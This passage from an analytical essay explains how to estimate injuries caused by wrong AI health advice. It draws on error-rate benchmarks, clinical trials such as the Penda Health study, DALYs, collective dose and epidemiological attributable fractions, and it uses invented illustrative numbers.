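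This creates two problems for the harm chain. The error rate in use depends on what people type, so a test that supplies a complete case description will understate it. The chain also leaves out people who are hurt because they misread or ignore a correct answer. One fix is to redefine e as the share of conversations that leave the user with a wrong plan, which would be over 55% in this study. Since e would then include part of a, the remaining factor should be only the chance that a person carries out the plan.

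Simulated users are not a substitute for the experiment with real people. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients, it named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

The participants were volunteers paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Current models are far stronger and may be better at asking about symptoms the user leaves out, so the percentages are out of date. But better models are unlikely to have removed the problem entirely, because the user still decides what to mention and what to believe.

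### Errors of omission and commission

Medical advice can be wrong because it recommends something harmful, such as a dangerous dose (an error of commission), or because it leaves out something the patient needs, such as an urgent test (an error of omission). In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark that counts both kinds of error, and revised it in mid-2026. Its 100 core cases come from messages in which Stanford doctors asked specialists for advice, and another 1,000 cases are variants with altered details.

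For each core case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or more counts as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as a commission. An error is severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing, which would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, about 1.5 times the worst model's rate.

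The share of omissions is high partly because of the grading. The automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it, and many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up. The result still matters for a, because a user can't "act on" missing advice. For an omission, a is the chance that the user does only what the answer says and nobody else supplies the missing step. A doctor who would have ordered a blood test anyway is unaffected when the answer omits it, but someone alone at home who has never heard of the test has no such protection, so a could be very different in the two settings.

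Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they chose. Access to AI improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. When physicians used the supplied GPT-5.4 assistant, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and left out many of its appropriate recommendations. Adding all its suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the assistant wrote.

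In this study, human review removed some good outputs as well as bad ones, although it is often treated only as a way to catch errors. A hospital that accounts for its doctors' review only by multiplying the error rate by some fraction below one would not count the patients who go without a test because the doctor ignored a correct suggestion.

### Why "potential harm" is not an injury rate

Wu and colleagues warn that NOHARM's rates are indicators for a selected set of cases, not rates of real clinical events. Its 24.6% is therefore not an estimate of the share of patients whom a model would injure.

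In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), clinicians rated answers to 140 medical questions from the public. They judged that 29.7% of answers from Flan-PaLM, a Google model, could lead to harm, compared with 5.9% from Med-PaLM, a version adapted to medicine, and 5.7% from other clinicians. These ratings describe possible harm, and reading them as injury rates would imply that clinicians' written answers injure about one reader in 18.

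The figures are high because Singhal and colleagues told the raters to assume that people might act on the answers, which in effect sets a to 1. An answer then counts as potentially harmful if h is more than negligible, whether the rater puts the chance of injury at 50% or 0.1%. The raters did estimate likelihood and severity separately, but a single clinician judged each answer, and Singhal and colleagues call the estimates subjective.

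An analyst can still use such ratings to separate the wrong answers that might hurt someone from those that almost certainly won't, and then estimate a and h for the first group alone.

### How little anyone knows about the last link

Direct evidence on h barely exists. In a narrative review that appeared in October 2026, Baydili and colleagues found many studies of whether AI health information is accurate or persuasive, but a lack of direct evidence on whether wrong AI advice leads to delayed treatment, complications, hospital admissions or deaths. A narrative review does not try to collect every study, and they caution that such evidence may exist in studies they did not read.

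These studies tend not to involve real patients. In one, researchers gave two chatbots 20 scenarios of suspected oral cancer over a week and collected 280 answers. Gemini's advice on referral was right 90% of the time, but in two high-risk scenarios it failed to recommend seeing a professional. Written scenarios can't show whether a real patient who followed that advice would have delayed care by months or seen a dentist the following week for some other reason.

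Until someone follows real users, the best available approach is probably to break h into parts and borrow what medicine already knows. For advice that wrongly tells people to wait, the parts are:

h = P(serious condition) × P(no correction in time) × P(injury from the delay)

Each probability applies only to the people who remain after the previous step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with chest pain follow a chatbot's wrong advice to stay at home, and 50 of them are having a heart attack. Thirty of the 50 call an ambulance anyway when the pain gets worse. Five of the other 20 suffer damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. Five injuries among 1,000 people make h 0.5%.

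Cardiologists could supply reasonable values for the first and last terms from patients who delayed seeking care for reasons unrelated to AI. The middle term is harder to estimate because it depends on how firmly the chatbot reassured people and whether they went back to it when the pain got worse. If ten people had called an ambulance instead of thirty, h would have doubled.

### Adding unlike harms

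A simple tally of injuries counts a rash and a death equally, so researchers usually weight injuries by severity. NOHARM's main score assigns a weight of 1 to a mild harm, 8 to a moderate harm and 24 to a severe harm.

Wu and colleagues chose the 1:8:24 weights by trying many combinations and taking the lowest at which the ranking of models stayed stable. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but the weights do not mean that a severe injury is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and this method gives no reason to use them when adding up suffering.

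Public-health researchers use disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, for that purpose. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. The total has two parts:

DALYs = (deaths × years of life lost per death) + (cases × disability weight × years of illness)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, and researchers usually derive it from surveys in which people compare health states. The table applies the formula to the invented chatbot's 2,000 serious injuries, whose outcomes are also invented.

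| Outcome | People | Calculation | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | 20 × 30 years | 600 |
| Permanent disability | 180 | 180 × 0.2 × 30 years | 1,080 |
| Injury that heals in three months | 1,800 | 1,800 × 0.1 × 0.25 years | 45 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | | **1,725** |

The injuries that heal make up 90% of the count but less than 3% of the DALYs. A developer trying to reduce the number of injuries would concentrate on them, while one trying to reduce DALYs would almost ignore them. The second priority seems better to most people, which is a strong argument for weighting injuries in some way.

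But a single total hides important information. The 600 DALYs from 20 deaths could also come from 24,000 three-month injuries, which many people, though not all, would consider less bad or worse than the deaths. Deaths of old people count for less than deaths of young people because they have fewer years to lose. Harms other than illness, such as a lost job or a ruined friendship, don't count unless they make someone ill. An analyst can avoid much of this by publishing the number of people at each level of severity next to the total, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

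### Tiny risks and enormous populations

Even a well-weighted total can questionably assume that every error carries the same small risk. Suppose a chatbot gives a million wrong answers that people follow, and 1,000 of them are dangerous, each with a 10% chance of injuring someone. That makes 100 injuries, an average of one per 10,000 errors. If the developer then eliminates 900,000 of the harmless errors, the average-risk calculation predicts that injuries will fall by 90%, but there will still be 100 because the dangerous errors remain.

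Radiation protection has argued about a similar calculation for decades. Its standard model assumes that the risk of cancer rises in a straight line with dose, with no safe threshold. Risks can then be added across people by multiplying the average dose by the number exposed, which gives the collective dose. At a typical value of about 5% risk of death per sievert (the unit of dose), giving a billion people 10 microsieverts each would produce

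1,000,000,000 × 0.00001 × 5% = 500 deaths

A person receives roughly ten microsieverts of radiation from natural sources in a day and a half. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most national rules, advises against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses spread over large populations (ICRP, 2007).

The main reason for the warning is that the 5% comes from people who received much larger doses, above all survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Evidence becomes weak below about 100 millisieverts, which is 10,000 times the dose in the example. The figure of 500 deaths therefore depends on the assumption that the straight line holds at very low doses. If the line is slightly wrong near zero, the true number could be none, and no study could detect 500 extra deaths among the hundreds of millions of cancer deaths that will occur in a billion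 people anyway.

Critics can reply that someone who imposes a risk of one in two million on a billion people should expect to kill about 500 of them. Ignoring small risks would let a polluter escape responsibility by spreading the pollution more thinly. ICRP's own principles also say that protection should keep down the number of people exposed as well as the size of their doses (*Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*), and ICRP (2021) still calls collective dose a valuable tool for choosing between protective measures.

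These positions conflict less than they seem to. An engineer choosing between two shielding designs of equal cost only needs to know which gives the lower collective dose, and the answer is the same whether the true risk is 5% per sievert or 0.5%, but estimating the number of deaths requires the actual value. Similarly, a developer can use a rough value of h to compare two versions of a chatbot, provided that both make the same kinds of error, long before h is known well enough to estimate how many people were harmed.

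The warning applies to the largest AI totals. Chandler estimated that there were 225 billion wrong AI Overviews a year. At one injury per billion errors, that would mean 225 injuries, and at one per million it would mean 225,000. No existing evidence favours either rate, so the choice of h would determine the result.

AI errors differ from radiation doses, however, in ways that help the analyst. A microsievert is the same physical quantity whoever receives it, whereas AI errors vary enormously. A wrong opening date for Bob Marley's house differs from a missed heart attack in kind, not only in severity. The low average risk per error probably reflects many errors with almost no risk and a few with a high one, and the injuries from those few are real. They are also easier to trace. A cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer, but a chatbot conversation leaves a record that researchers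 could in principle compare with the patient's outcome.

AI errors resemble radiation more closely when their harm builds up, as when hundreds of false assurances feed a delusion. The shape of the dose-response curve at low exposure is then as uncertain as it is for radiation, so extrapolating in a straight line from heavy users could give a badly wrong estimate of the risk to occasional ones.

For one-off errors, it makes more sense to estimate injuries only from the kinds of error that could plausibly hurt someone, and to report the number of other errors without estimating injuries from them. But if the billions of seemingly harmless errors do carry some tiny risk, the injury estimate will be too low, and nobody yet knows by how much.

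## Attributable fractions and the comparison they rest on

Some people who are harmed after a chatbot gives them bad advice would have suffered the same harm without the advice. Other people avoid an injury because they asked the chatbot. The harm chain doesn't account for either group. To include them, an analyst needs a baseline, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the AI system or with a named alternative.

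Return to the invented health chatbot, whose 10 million users suffer 2,000 serious injuries a year after wrong answers to urgent questions. Suppose that these are the only serious injuries that follow such questions, and that the same people would have suffered 2,500 if they had decided alone. Gross harm is still 2,000, because each of those injuries passed through an error. Net harm is

2,000 − 2,500 = −500

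On balance, the chatbot prevents 500 injuries a year. Many participants in the experiment by Bean and colleagues misread correct answers. If some users were also injured because they misread correct answers, those injuries would count towards net harm but not gross harm.

### Who is worse off inside a good average

A net figure of −500 does not reveal how many people the chatbot made worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, offer a definition that keeps those people visible. They compare how well off each person is with how well off the same person would have been under a default action, such as giving no treatment:

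harm = max(0, outcome under the default − actual outcome)

benefit = max(0, actual outcome − outcome under the default)

The "max" sets harm to zero for anyone who gained, so one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss. Average benefit minus average harm equals the average change in outcomes across everyone.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

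| | Patients who survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

A patient counts as killed by a treatment only if they would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments with the same survival rate and observe that doctors favour the one that never kills anybody, a difference that survival rates alone do not show.

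The chatbot's −500 is just as ambiguous, because its meaning depends on how many of the 2,000 people injured with the chatbot are among the 2,500 who would have been injured without it.

| Injured either way | Injured only with the chatbot | Injured only without it | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 500 | −500 |
| 1,200 | 800 | 1,300 | −500 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,500 | −500 |

Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish between these rows, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot. Choosing between them requires a causal model of how the advice changes what happens to people.

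Whether the choice matters is partly an ethical question. Someone who cares only about the number of injuries will prefer to have the chatbot in all three cases. Richens and colleagues let a decision-maker give extra weight to harm. In the middle row, a person who thinks causing an injury is more than 1.625 times as bad as failing to prevent one (1,300 / 800) would reject the chatbot. Rejecting it would mean 500 more injuries, which seems a lot, but medicine does hold doctors to a stricter standard for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent.

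Differences between *groups* are easier to measure than differences between individuals. Suppose the chatbot works well in English and badly in another language.

| Language | Users | Injuries if they decide alone | Injuries with the chatbot | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 million | 2,300 | 1,500 | −800 |
| Other | 1 million | 200 | 500 | +300 |
| **Total** | **10 million** | **2,500** | **2,000** | **−500** |

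The second group's risk rises from 2 to 5 in 10,000. A trial that reported only the total would not show this increase, and a developer who could have sent those million people to a nurse instead would miss it.

### Nothing, a web search or a nurse

Net harm can change sign with the baseline. The values below are again invented.

| What the same people would have done | Injuries | Net harm of the chatbot |
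|---|---|---|
| Decided alone | 2,500 | −500 |
| Searched the web | 2,100 | −100 |
| Rung a nurse | 1,200 | +800 |

AI advice tends to look best when the alternative is doing nothing. In the NOHARM benchmark, an adviser that recommended nothing scored worse than every model. Web search is a harder alternative to beat. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the control group, who mostly searched the web, did at least as well as the chatbot users. A current chatbot might well beat a search engine, but it would have to do so when used by ordinary people.

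A chatbot's advice should be compared with a clinician's when it leads someone to skip an appointment, but not when the person has no doctor to call at night. Richens and colleagues similarly suggest a placebo as the default baseline for judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent decision.

The best baseline for estimating a product's effect on its actual users is probably the mix of things they would otherwise have done. If 60% would have decided alone, 30% would have searched the web and 10% would have rung a nurse, and the three groups face similar risks, the baseline is 2,250 injuries and net harm is −250. The mix can change, because fewer people may think of ringing a nurse once they are used to asking a chatbot, and the health service may close the phone line.

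### A measured comparison in Nairobi

Few studies have measured a baseline in real care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports one from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

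Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to have the tool. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, 57 clinicians with it and 49 without it handled 39,579 visits (the abstract gives 39,849). A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, then rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. The main analysis covers visits from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

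| Type of error | Relative risk with the tool (95% interval) | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 0.68 (0.60–0.78) | 28% | 19% |
| Investigations | 0.90 (0.81–0.99) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 (0.76–0.93) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) | 57% | 49% |

The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error. They show why the baseline matters, because treatment errors in half of all visits would look scandalous to anyone who saw only the AI group.

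These are relative risks of *error*, as judged from written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in record-keeping. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The evidence on patients' health is much weaker. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 24,000 answered calls in each group, and the study had fewer than 8,000. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere.

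Staff filed 12 safety reports, including one death in each group, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. Even if no case went unreported, zero cases in 20,589 visits is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5 per 10,000, by the rule of three.

During the first month, while Penda was still speeding up the tool and refining its prompts, diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, and both results were compatible with no effect. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved, while the underlying model stayed the same. The relative risk of 0.84 therefore measures the combined effect of GPT-4o and Penda's software, staff and management, and another clinic could get a very different result from the same model.

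### From a relative risk to a share of cases

Epidemiologists use relative risks to work out how much of a disease an exposure accounts for. Suppose 20% of 100,000 adults use a chatbot, and over a year 1.5% of users and 1% of non-users suffer some injury, so the relative risk (RR) is 1.5. Suppose also that chatbot use is the only relevant difference between the two groups.

| | People | Cases | Cases expected at the non-users' risk | Excess |
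|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Non-users | 80,000 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1,100** | **1,000** | **100** |

The attributable fraction among the exposed is the share of users' cases that would not have occurred without the chatbot, here 100 of 300:

(RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5 = 33%

The population attributable fraction is the share of *everyone's* cases that would not have occurred, here 100 of 1,100. Morton Levin published a formula for it in 1953, in work on smoking and lung cancer. With p as the share of the population exposed, it is

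p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)) = 0.1 / 1.1 = 9.1%

Olli Miettinen later gave a version that starts from the cases. It multiplies the share of cases who were exposed, 300 of 1,100, by the attributable fraction among the exposed:

27.3% × 33.3% = 9.1%

If an exposure protects people, its relative risk (RR) is below 1 and its attributable fraction is negative. The chatbot with 2,000 injuries, compared with 2,500 expected without it, has a relative risk of 0.8 and an attributable fraction of −25%, because the 500 avoided injuries are a quarter of the 2,000 that happened. The prevented fraction, 1 − RR, is easier to interpret. It is 20%, the share of the 2,500 expected injuries that the chatbot prevented.

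A related measure, the preventable fraction, is the share of current cases that would disappear if everyone were exposed:

(1 − p)(1 − RR) / (1 − p(1 − RR))

If half of Penda's visits have the tool and the relative risk of a diagnostic error with the tool is 0.84, giving it to the remaining clinicians would remove 0.08 / 0.92, or 8.7%, of the diagnostic errors that still occur.

### When users and non-users differ

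People who use chatbots may be younger, lonelier or sicker than people who don't. A factor that affects both who is exposed and who gets ill is a confounder, and researchers usually adjust the relative risk for it by comparing people who are alike in that respect. The adjusted relative risk is the better estimate of the exposure's effect, but using it in Levin's formula is a common mistake that gives the wrong answer.

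Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, show how Levin's formula can give the wrong answer when it uses an adjusted relative risk. In their invented population, 45% of people have high blood pressure. Among equally active people, high blood pressure raises the risk of a disease by half, so the adjusted relative risk is 1.5. Inactive people are more likely to have high blood pressure, and they have twice the risk of the disease regardless of their blood pressure. Removing high blood pressure would reduce the overall risk from 15% to 12%, so the true attributable fraction is 20%. Levin's formula gives 18.4% because it assumes that people with high blood pressure would otherwise have the population's average risk of 12%. Their risk would actually be 13.3%, because they are less active on average.

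Using the unadjusted relative risk of 1.83 instead gives 27%, which is further from the truth. Miettinen's formula gives the right answer with the adjusted one, because 60% of the cases have high blood pressure and a third of 60% is 20%. (The paper prints the third as two-thirds, but its answer is correct.)

The error can be much larger. In every row of the next table, 20% of people use a chatbot and the adjusted relative risk is 1.5.

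| Users' underlying health | Unadjusted relative risk | Share of cases who are users | True fraction | Levin's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than non-users' | 1.0 | 20.0% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| The same | 1.5 | 27.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Worse than non-users' | 2.5 | 38.5% | 12.8% | 9.1% |

For heart attacks the first row may be the most realistic, if users are mostly young. For suicide it could be the last.

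If the exposure is more dangerous for some groups than for others, Miettinen's formula is correct only with the relative risk for the people actually exposed. Ferguson and colleagues change their example so that high blood pressure triples the risk for inactive people. The true fraction is then 38.5%, but Miettinen's formula gives 34.6% with the relative risk for the whole population, and Levin's gives 31%.

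Analysts keep using Levin's formula because surveys often report how many people in a population are exposed, but few sources report how many of the cases were exposed. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes the same pitfall in estimates of cancer from shift work. For chatbots, the exposed share of cases is even harder to find, because hospitals have no routine reason to ask a patient with a burst appendix whether a chatbot had advised waiting.

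### The 400,000 deaths

The best-known failure of an attributable fraction concerned obesity in the United States. In March 2004, the CDC announced in *Physical Inactivity and Poor Nutrition Catching up to Tobacco* (2004) that inactivity and poor nutrition were close to overtaking tobacco as a cause of death. The claim came from *Actual causes of death in the United States, 2000*, in which Mokdad, Marks and colleagues (2004) attributed 435,000 deaths to tobacco and 400,000, or 16.6% of all deaths, to poor diet and inactivity (original table reproduced in U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, *The Leading and Actual Causes of Death, United States, 2000*).

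Landers (2004) reports in *Calculating obesity's toll is more than a number* that CDC experts had admitted a computational error by the end of the year. The corrected figure was 365,000.

A much larger revision followed in April 2005. Flegal, Graubard and colleagues (2005), in *Excess Deaths Associated With Underweight, Overweight, and Obesity*, estimated that obesity was associated with 111,909 excess deaths in 2000, with a 95% interval from 53,754 to 170,064. People who were overweight but not obese had 86,094 fewer deaths than they would have had at the death rates of people of normal weight. Together, the two groups had 25,814 excess deaths, with an interval that included zero. The earlier total covers something slightly different, since a poor diet can kill a thin person, but Flegal and colleagues treat it as an estimate of deaths from obesity.

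The estimates differed partly because the earlier ones came from putting adjusted relative risks into a formula meant for unadjusted ones, without allowing for the weaker link between weight and death in old age. When Flegal and colleagues applied both methods to the same data, their own method gave results more than 20% lower.

The choice of data mattered far more. Flegal and colleagues took their relative risks from three rounds of NHANES, a national survey that weighs and measures its participants, with follow-up on which participants had died. The next table applies the relative risks from each round to the US population in 2000.

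| Source of the relative risks | Excess deaths from obesity in 2000 |
|---|---|
| First round, 1971–75 | 298,808 |
| Second round, 1976–80 | 26,917 |
| Third round, 1988–94 | 43,650 |
| All three combined | 111,909 |

Better treatment of heart disease may have made obesity less deadly, though Flegal and colleagues warn that the differences in risk could also be due to chance. AI changes faster than medicine did in those decades, so a relative risk measured among people who used a chatbot in 2024 may be out of date before the study is published.

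The estimate also depended on the comparison group. Narrowing "normal weight" from a body mass index of 18.5–25 to one of 23–25 raised the estimated number of deaths due to obesity from 111,909 to 164,836, with no change in the data about obese people.

Attributable fractions are especially sensitive to small errors in relative risk when an exposure is common and its relative risk is only slightly above 1. Flegal and colleagues calculate that in a population with 2 million deaths a year and 30% obesity, a relative risk of 1.2 implies 113,000 deaths from obesity, and one of 1.4 implies 214,000. Estimates for chatbots could easily have the same problem. About a third of American adults use them for health, so a relative risk of 1.1 for some injury would attribute 3.2% of cases to chatbots, and a relative risk of 1.2 would attribute 6.3%. Ordinary confounding can produce the difference between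 a relative risk of 1.1 and one of 1.2.

### Why an error rate is not a relative risk

None of these formulas can be calculated from a benchmark error rate, because a relative risk compares how often people are harmed with and without an exposure, while an error rate describes only the system's outputs. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's urgent answers are wrong and 2 in 10,000 users are injured. With that same error rate, the relative risk is 0.8 if the injury rate without the chatbot is 2.5 in 10,000, and 1.67 if it is 1.2 in 10,000.

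We also can't estimate the change in harm by dividing one model's error rate by another's. The share of wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews fell from 15% to 9% between October 2025 and February 2026, a ratio of 0.6. Injuries would have fallen in the same proportion only if dangerous and harmless errors had become rarer at the same pace, and nobody has checked whether they did.

Three kinds of study could supply a relative risk of injury:

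- A randomised trial gives some people access to the system and follows everyone's health. This deals with confounding best, but rare injuries demand enormous numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.5 to 2 injuries per 10,000 people, a trial would need about 1.4 million people in each group.
- A cohort study links records of use to medical records and compares users with similar non-users. It can be large enough, if companies and health services agree to share data, but users and non-users may differ in ways that nobody recorded.
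- A case-control study starts with injured people and asks about their earlier exposure. It is the cheapest design for rare outcomes, and it supplies the share of cases that Miettinen's formula needs.

To illustrate the last design, suppose that 240 of 1,000 people who reached hospital dangerously late with a heart attack had asked a chatbot about their symptoms. In a comparison sample of 1,000 heart-attack patients, late or prompt, 174 had asked one. The odds of having asked are 240/760 in the first group and 174/826 in the second. Their ratio is 1.5, which estimates the relative risk of arriving late because the comparison sample includes both late and prompt patients. If the link is causal, a relative risk of 1.5 means that a third of the late arrivals among people who asked a chatbot are attributable to asking. Since 24% of the late arrivals had asked, chatbots account for 8% of all late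 arrivals.

That is a big assumption, because people with vague symptoms are probably more likely to consult a chatbot than people with crushing chest pain, and they would also be slower to call an ambulance even without chatbots. The researchers would need to compare patients whose symptoms began in the same way.

### When illness leads people to the chatbot

The obesity dispute also involved reverse causation, in which the outcome, or an early stage of it, causes the exposure. In *Underweight, Overweight, Obesity, and Excess Deaths*, Willett, Hu and colleagues (2005) called the new estimate flawed and misleading. They argued that chronic disease often makes people thin years before it kills them. If so, the normal-weight group included people who were already dying, which made obesity look safer than it was.

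To test whether hidden illness had distorted the results, Flegal, in *Supplemental Analyses for Estimates of Excess Deaths*, left out people who had ever smoked, people who were in poor health at the start, and deaths in the first three years. If it had, the risk for overweight people should have risen above that of the normal-weight group. In the combined data, it stayed below in every analysis. That is fairly good evidence against a large bias, although these exclusions could all miss a disease that takes ten years to kill.

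The bias is likely to make chatbots look more dangerous than they are. Distressed people may turn to a chatbot because they are distressed, and OpenAI's figures for users in crisis cannot be used to tell them apart from people whom ChatGPT made worse. Suppose a companion chatbot has no effect on self-harm. In a population of a million, 5% are severely distressed and have a 2% yearly risk of self-harm, while everyone else has a 0.1% risk. Of the distressed people, 40% use the chatbot, compared with 10% of the others.

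| | People | Cases of self-harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 115,000 | 495 | 0.43% |
| Non-users | 885,000 | 1,455 | 0.16% |

The relative risk is 2.6, and Levin's formula attributes 15.7% of all cases, about 306 people a year, to a harmless product.

Measuring distress before people first use the chatbot would remove this bias, if the measure is good. Leaving out early cases, as Flegal did, would remove some of it, but a three-year gap is impractical for products that change every few months. A company that releases a feature to randomly chosen users first could do better, because the users who get it early should be no more distressed to begin with than those who wait.

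### Cases brought forward

Even an unbiased study may not count everyone harmed by an exposure. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) imagine a group of soldiers who were present at a nuclear test and had 24 cases of leukaemia over the next 20 years. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases, so the excess is six and the attributable fraction is 25%.

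The radiation may have caused six of the 24 leukaemia cases and played no part in the others. Or it may have made all 24 cases start five years early, harming everyone who fell ill, and the six are those whose illness would otherwise have begun after the study ended. Greenland and Robins call the share of cases that would not have occurred by the end of the study period the excess fraction, which is 25% either way. The etiologic fraction is the share of cases in which the exposure played any causal part, and it could be 25% or 100%. A larger study would not settle which, because the answer depends on biology that cannot be inferred from case counts.

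The gap between the etiologic fraction and the excess fraction widens with longer follow-up. Rabies killed essentially all its victims in the nineteenth century, so its etiologic fraction for death was 100%. Over 120 years of follow-up, its excess fraction is zero, because everyone would have died by then without rabies.

The distinction could matter in court. If compensation requires that an exposure more probably than not caused the illness, an attributable fraction of 25% would defeat all 24 soldiers' claims, even if radiation had made each of them ill five years earlier. The same problem would arise if a chatbot brought on psychosis a year early in people who would have developed it anyway.

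The excess fraction is the right measure for a planner who wants to know how many people will be injured by a certain date. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend estimating years of healthy life lost, which requires only a good comparison group. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* repeats the advice to treat the excess fraction as a lower limit on the etiologic fraction. That limit may be of little use for a chatbot that helps some users and hurts others, because the excess can be negative even when hundreds of people are worse off.

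### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. Some lung cancers occur only when a person has both smoked and been exposed to asbestos. Removing either cause would have prevented these cases, so they count in full towards both fractions.

AI injuries will often have several causes too. Suppose that 100 people suffer lasting damage because they reached hospital late with a stroke. A correct answer from a chatbot would have protected 60 of them, and a faster ambulance service would have protected 70, including 40 whom either change alone would have protected. The attributable fractions are therefore 60% and 70%. Each fraction describes a different change, and the 40 people count towards both, so the fractions should not be added or drawn as slices of a pie. The two changes together would have protected 90 people. The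 calculation cannot determine how the chatbot's developer and the ambulance service should share the blame for the 40, which is a legal and moral question.

Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, describes another misuse of the measure, which is to define exposure so broadly that the fraction is large but explains little. Being over 15, for example, accounts for practically all breast cancer. Suppose that among 100,000 people, 5,000 heavy chatbot users have a 3% risk of some illness, 45,000 light users have a 1.1% risk and 50,000 non-users have a 1% risk. If the exposure is heavy use, the attributable fraction is 8.5%. If the exposure is any use, the fraction rises to 12.7%, but the average risk among the exposed falls from 3% to 1.3%. A campaigner might prefer the second definition for its larger fraction, but the first is far more useful for identifying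 the people at high risk.

### Exposures that nobody could remove

The standard interpretation of an attributable fraction is the share of cases that would disappear if the exposure were removed. Levine objects that this means little unless someone can name an intervention that would remove the extra risk and change nothing else. Persuading obese people to eat better and exercise would affect death rates differently from giving them all liposuction, and estimates of the deaths attributable to obesity describe neither effect. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* adds that such fractions are easy to misuse as a ranking of preventable causes, although they don't show whether anyone can prevent those causes.

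The objection is strong, and for AI the best reply is to calculate the effects of specific changes. Withdrawing the hypothetical chatbot would prevent the 2,000 injuries that result from its errors, but would cause 2,500 others if its users then decided alone. Correcting half of its dangerous answers might prevent up to 1,000 injuries. Referring the million people it serves badly to a nurse would prevent at least 300, if they fared no worse with the nurse than they would have alone. A developer could make any of these changes, and a trial could test the last two.

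Some AI exposures are so widespread that there is no suitable unexposed group for comparison. Almost everyone who searches the web sees AI Overviews, and people who never go online differ from those who do in too many ways to serve as a baseline. Google could create a comparison group by withholding health overviews from a random share of users, much as Agarwal and Sen did on a small scale when they studied clicks, but it would also need data on the users' later health.

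## Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

The invented health chatbot's 2,000 serious injuries a year are the product of five single numbers. A company would know its number of users, N, fairly well, but would have only a rough idea of the questions per user (q), the error rate in use (e), the chance of acting on a wrong answer (a) and the chance of injury from doing so (h). Doubt about them has several sources, and each needs a different remedy:

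- Sampling error comes from checking only some of the answers or people. If graders find 50 wrong answers in a random 1,000, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. Grading 100,000 answers would make it about a tenth as wide.
- Systematic bias pushes a measurement in one direction, as when test questions are harder than real ones. A bigger sample of the same questions gives the same wrong answer more precisely.
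- Variation between people is a fact about the world. Some users ask no urgent questions and others ask forty, and research can describe that spread but not remove it.
- The model itself may be wrong. The harm chain leaves out people who are hurt because they misread a correct answer, for example, and no improvement in its five inputs will bring them back.

Published uncertainty ranges often account for little besides sampling error. When Flegal and colleagues estimated obesity deaths from each of their three surveys separately, all three results fell outside the 95% interval around the overall estimate. Some of that scatter could be chance, since each survey is smaller than the three combined.

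### Ranges for the chatbot

Suppose analysts express their uncertainty about the chatbot as 95% ranges. The ranges for q, e and a each run from half to double the original value, and the range for h runs from a fifth of the original value to five times it. That gives 1 to 4 for q, 2.5% to 10% for e, 10% to 40% for a, and 0.2% to 5% for h.

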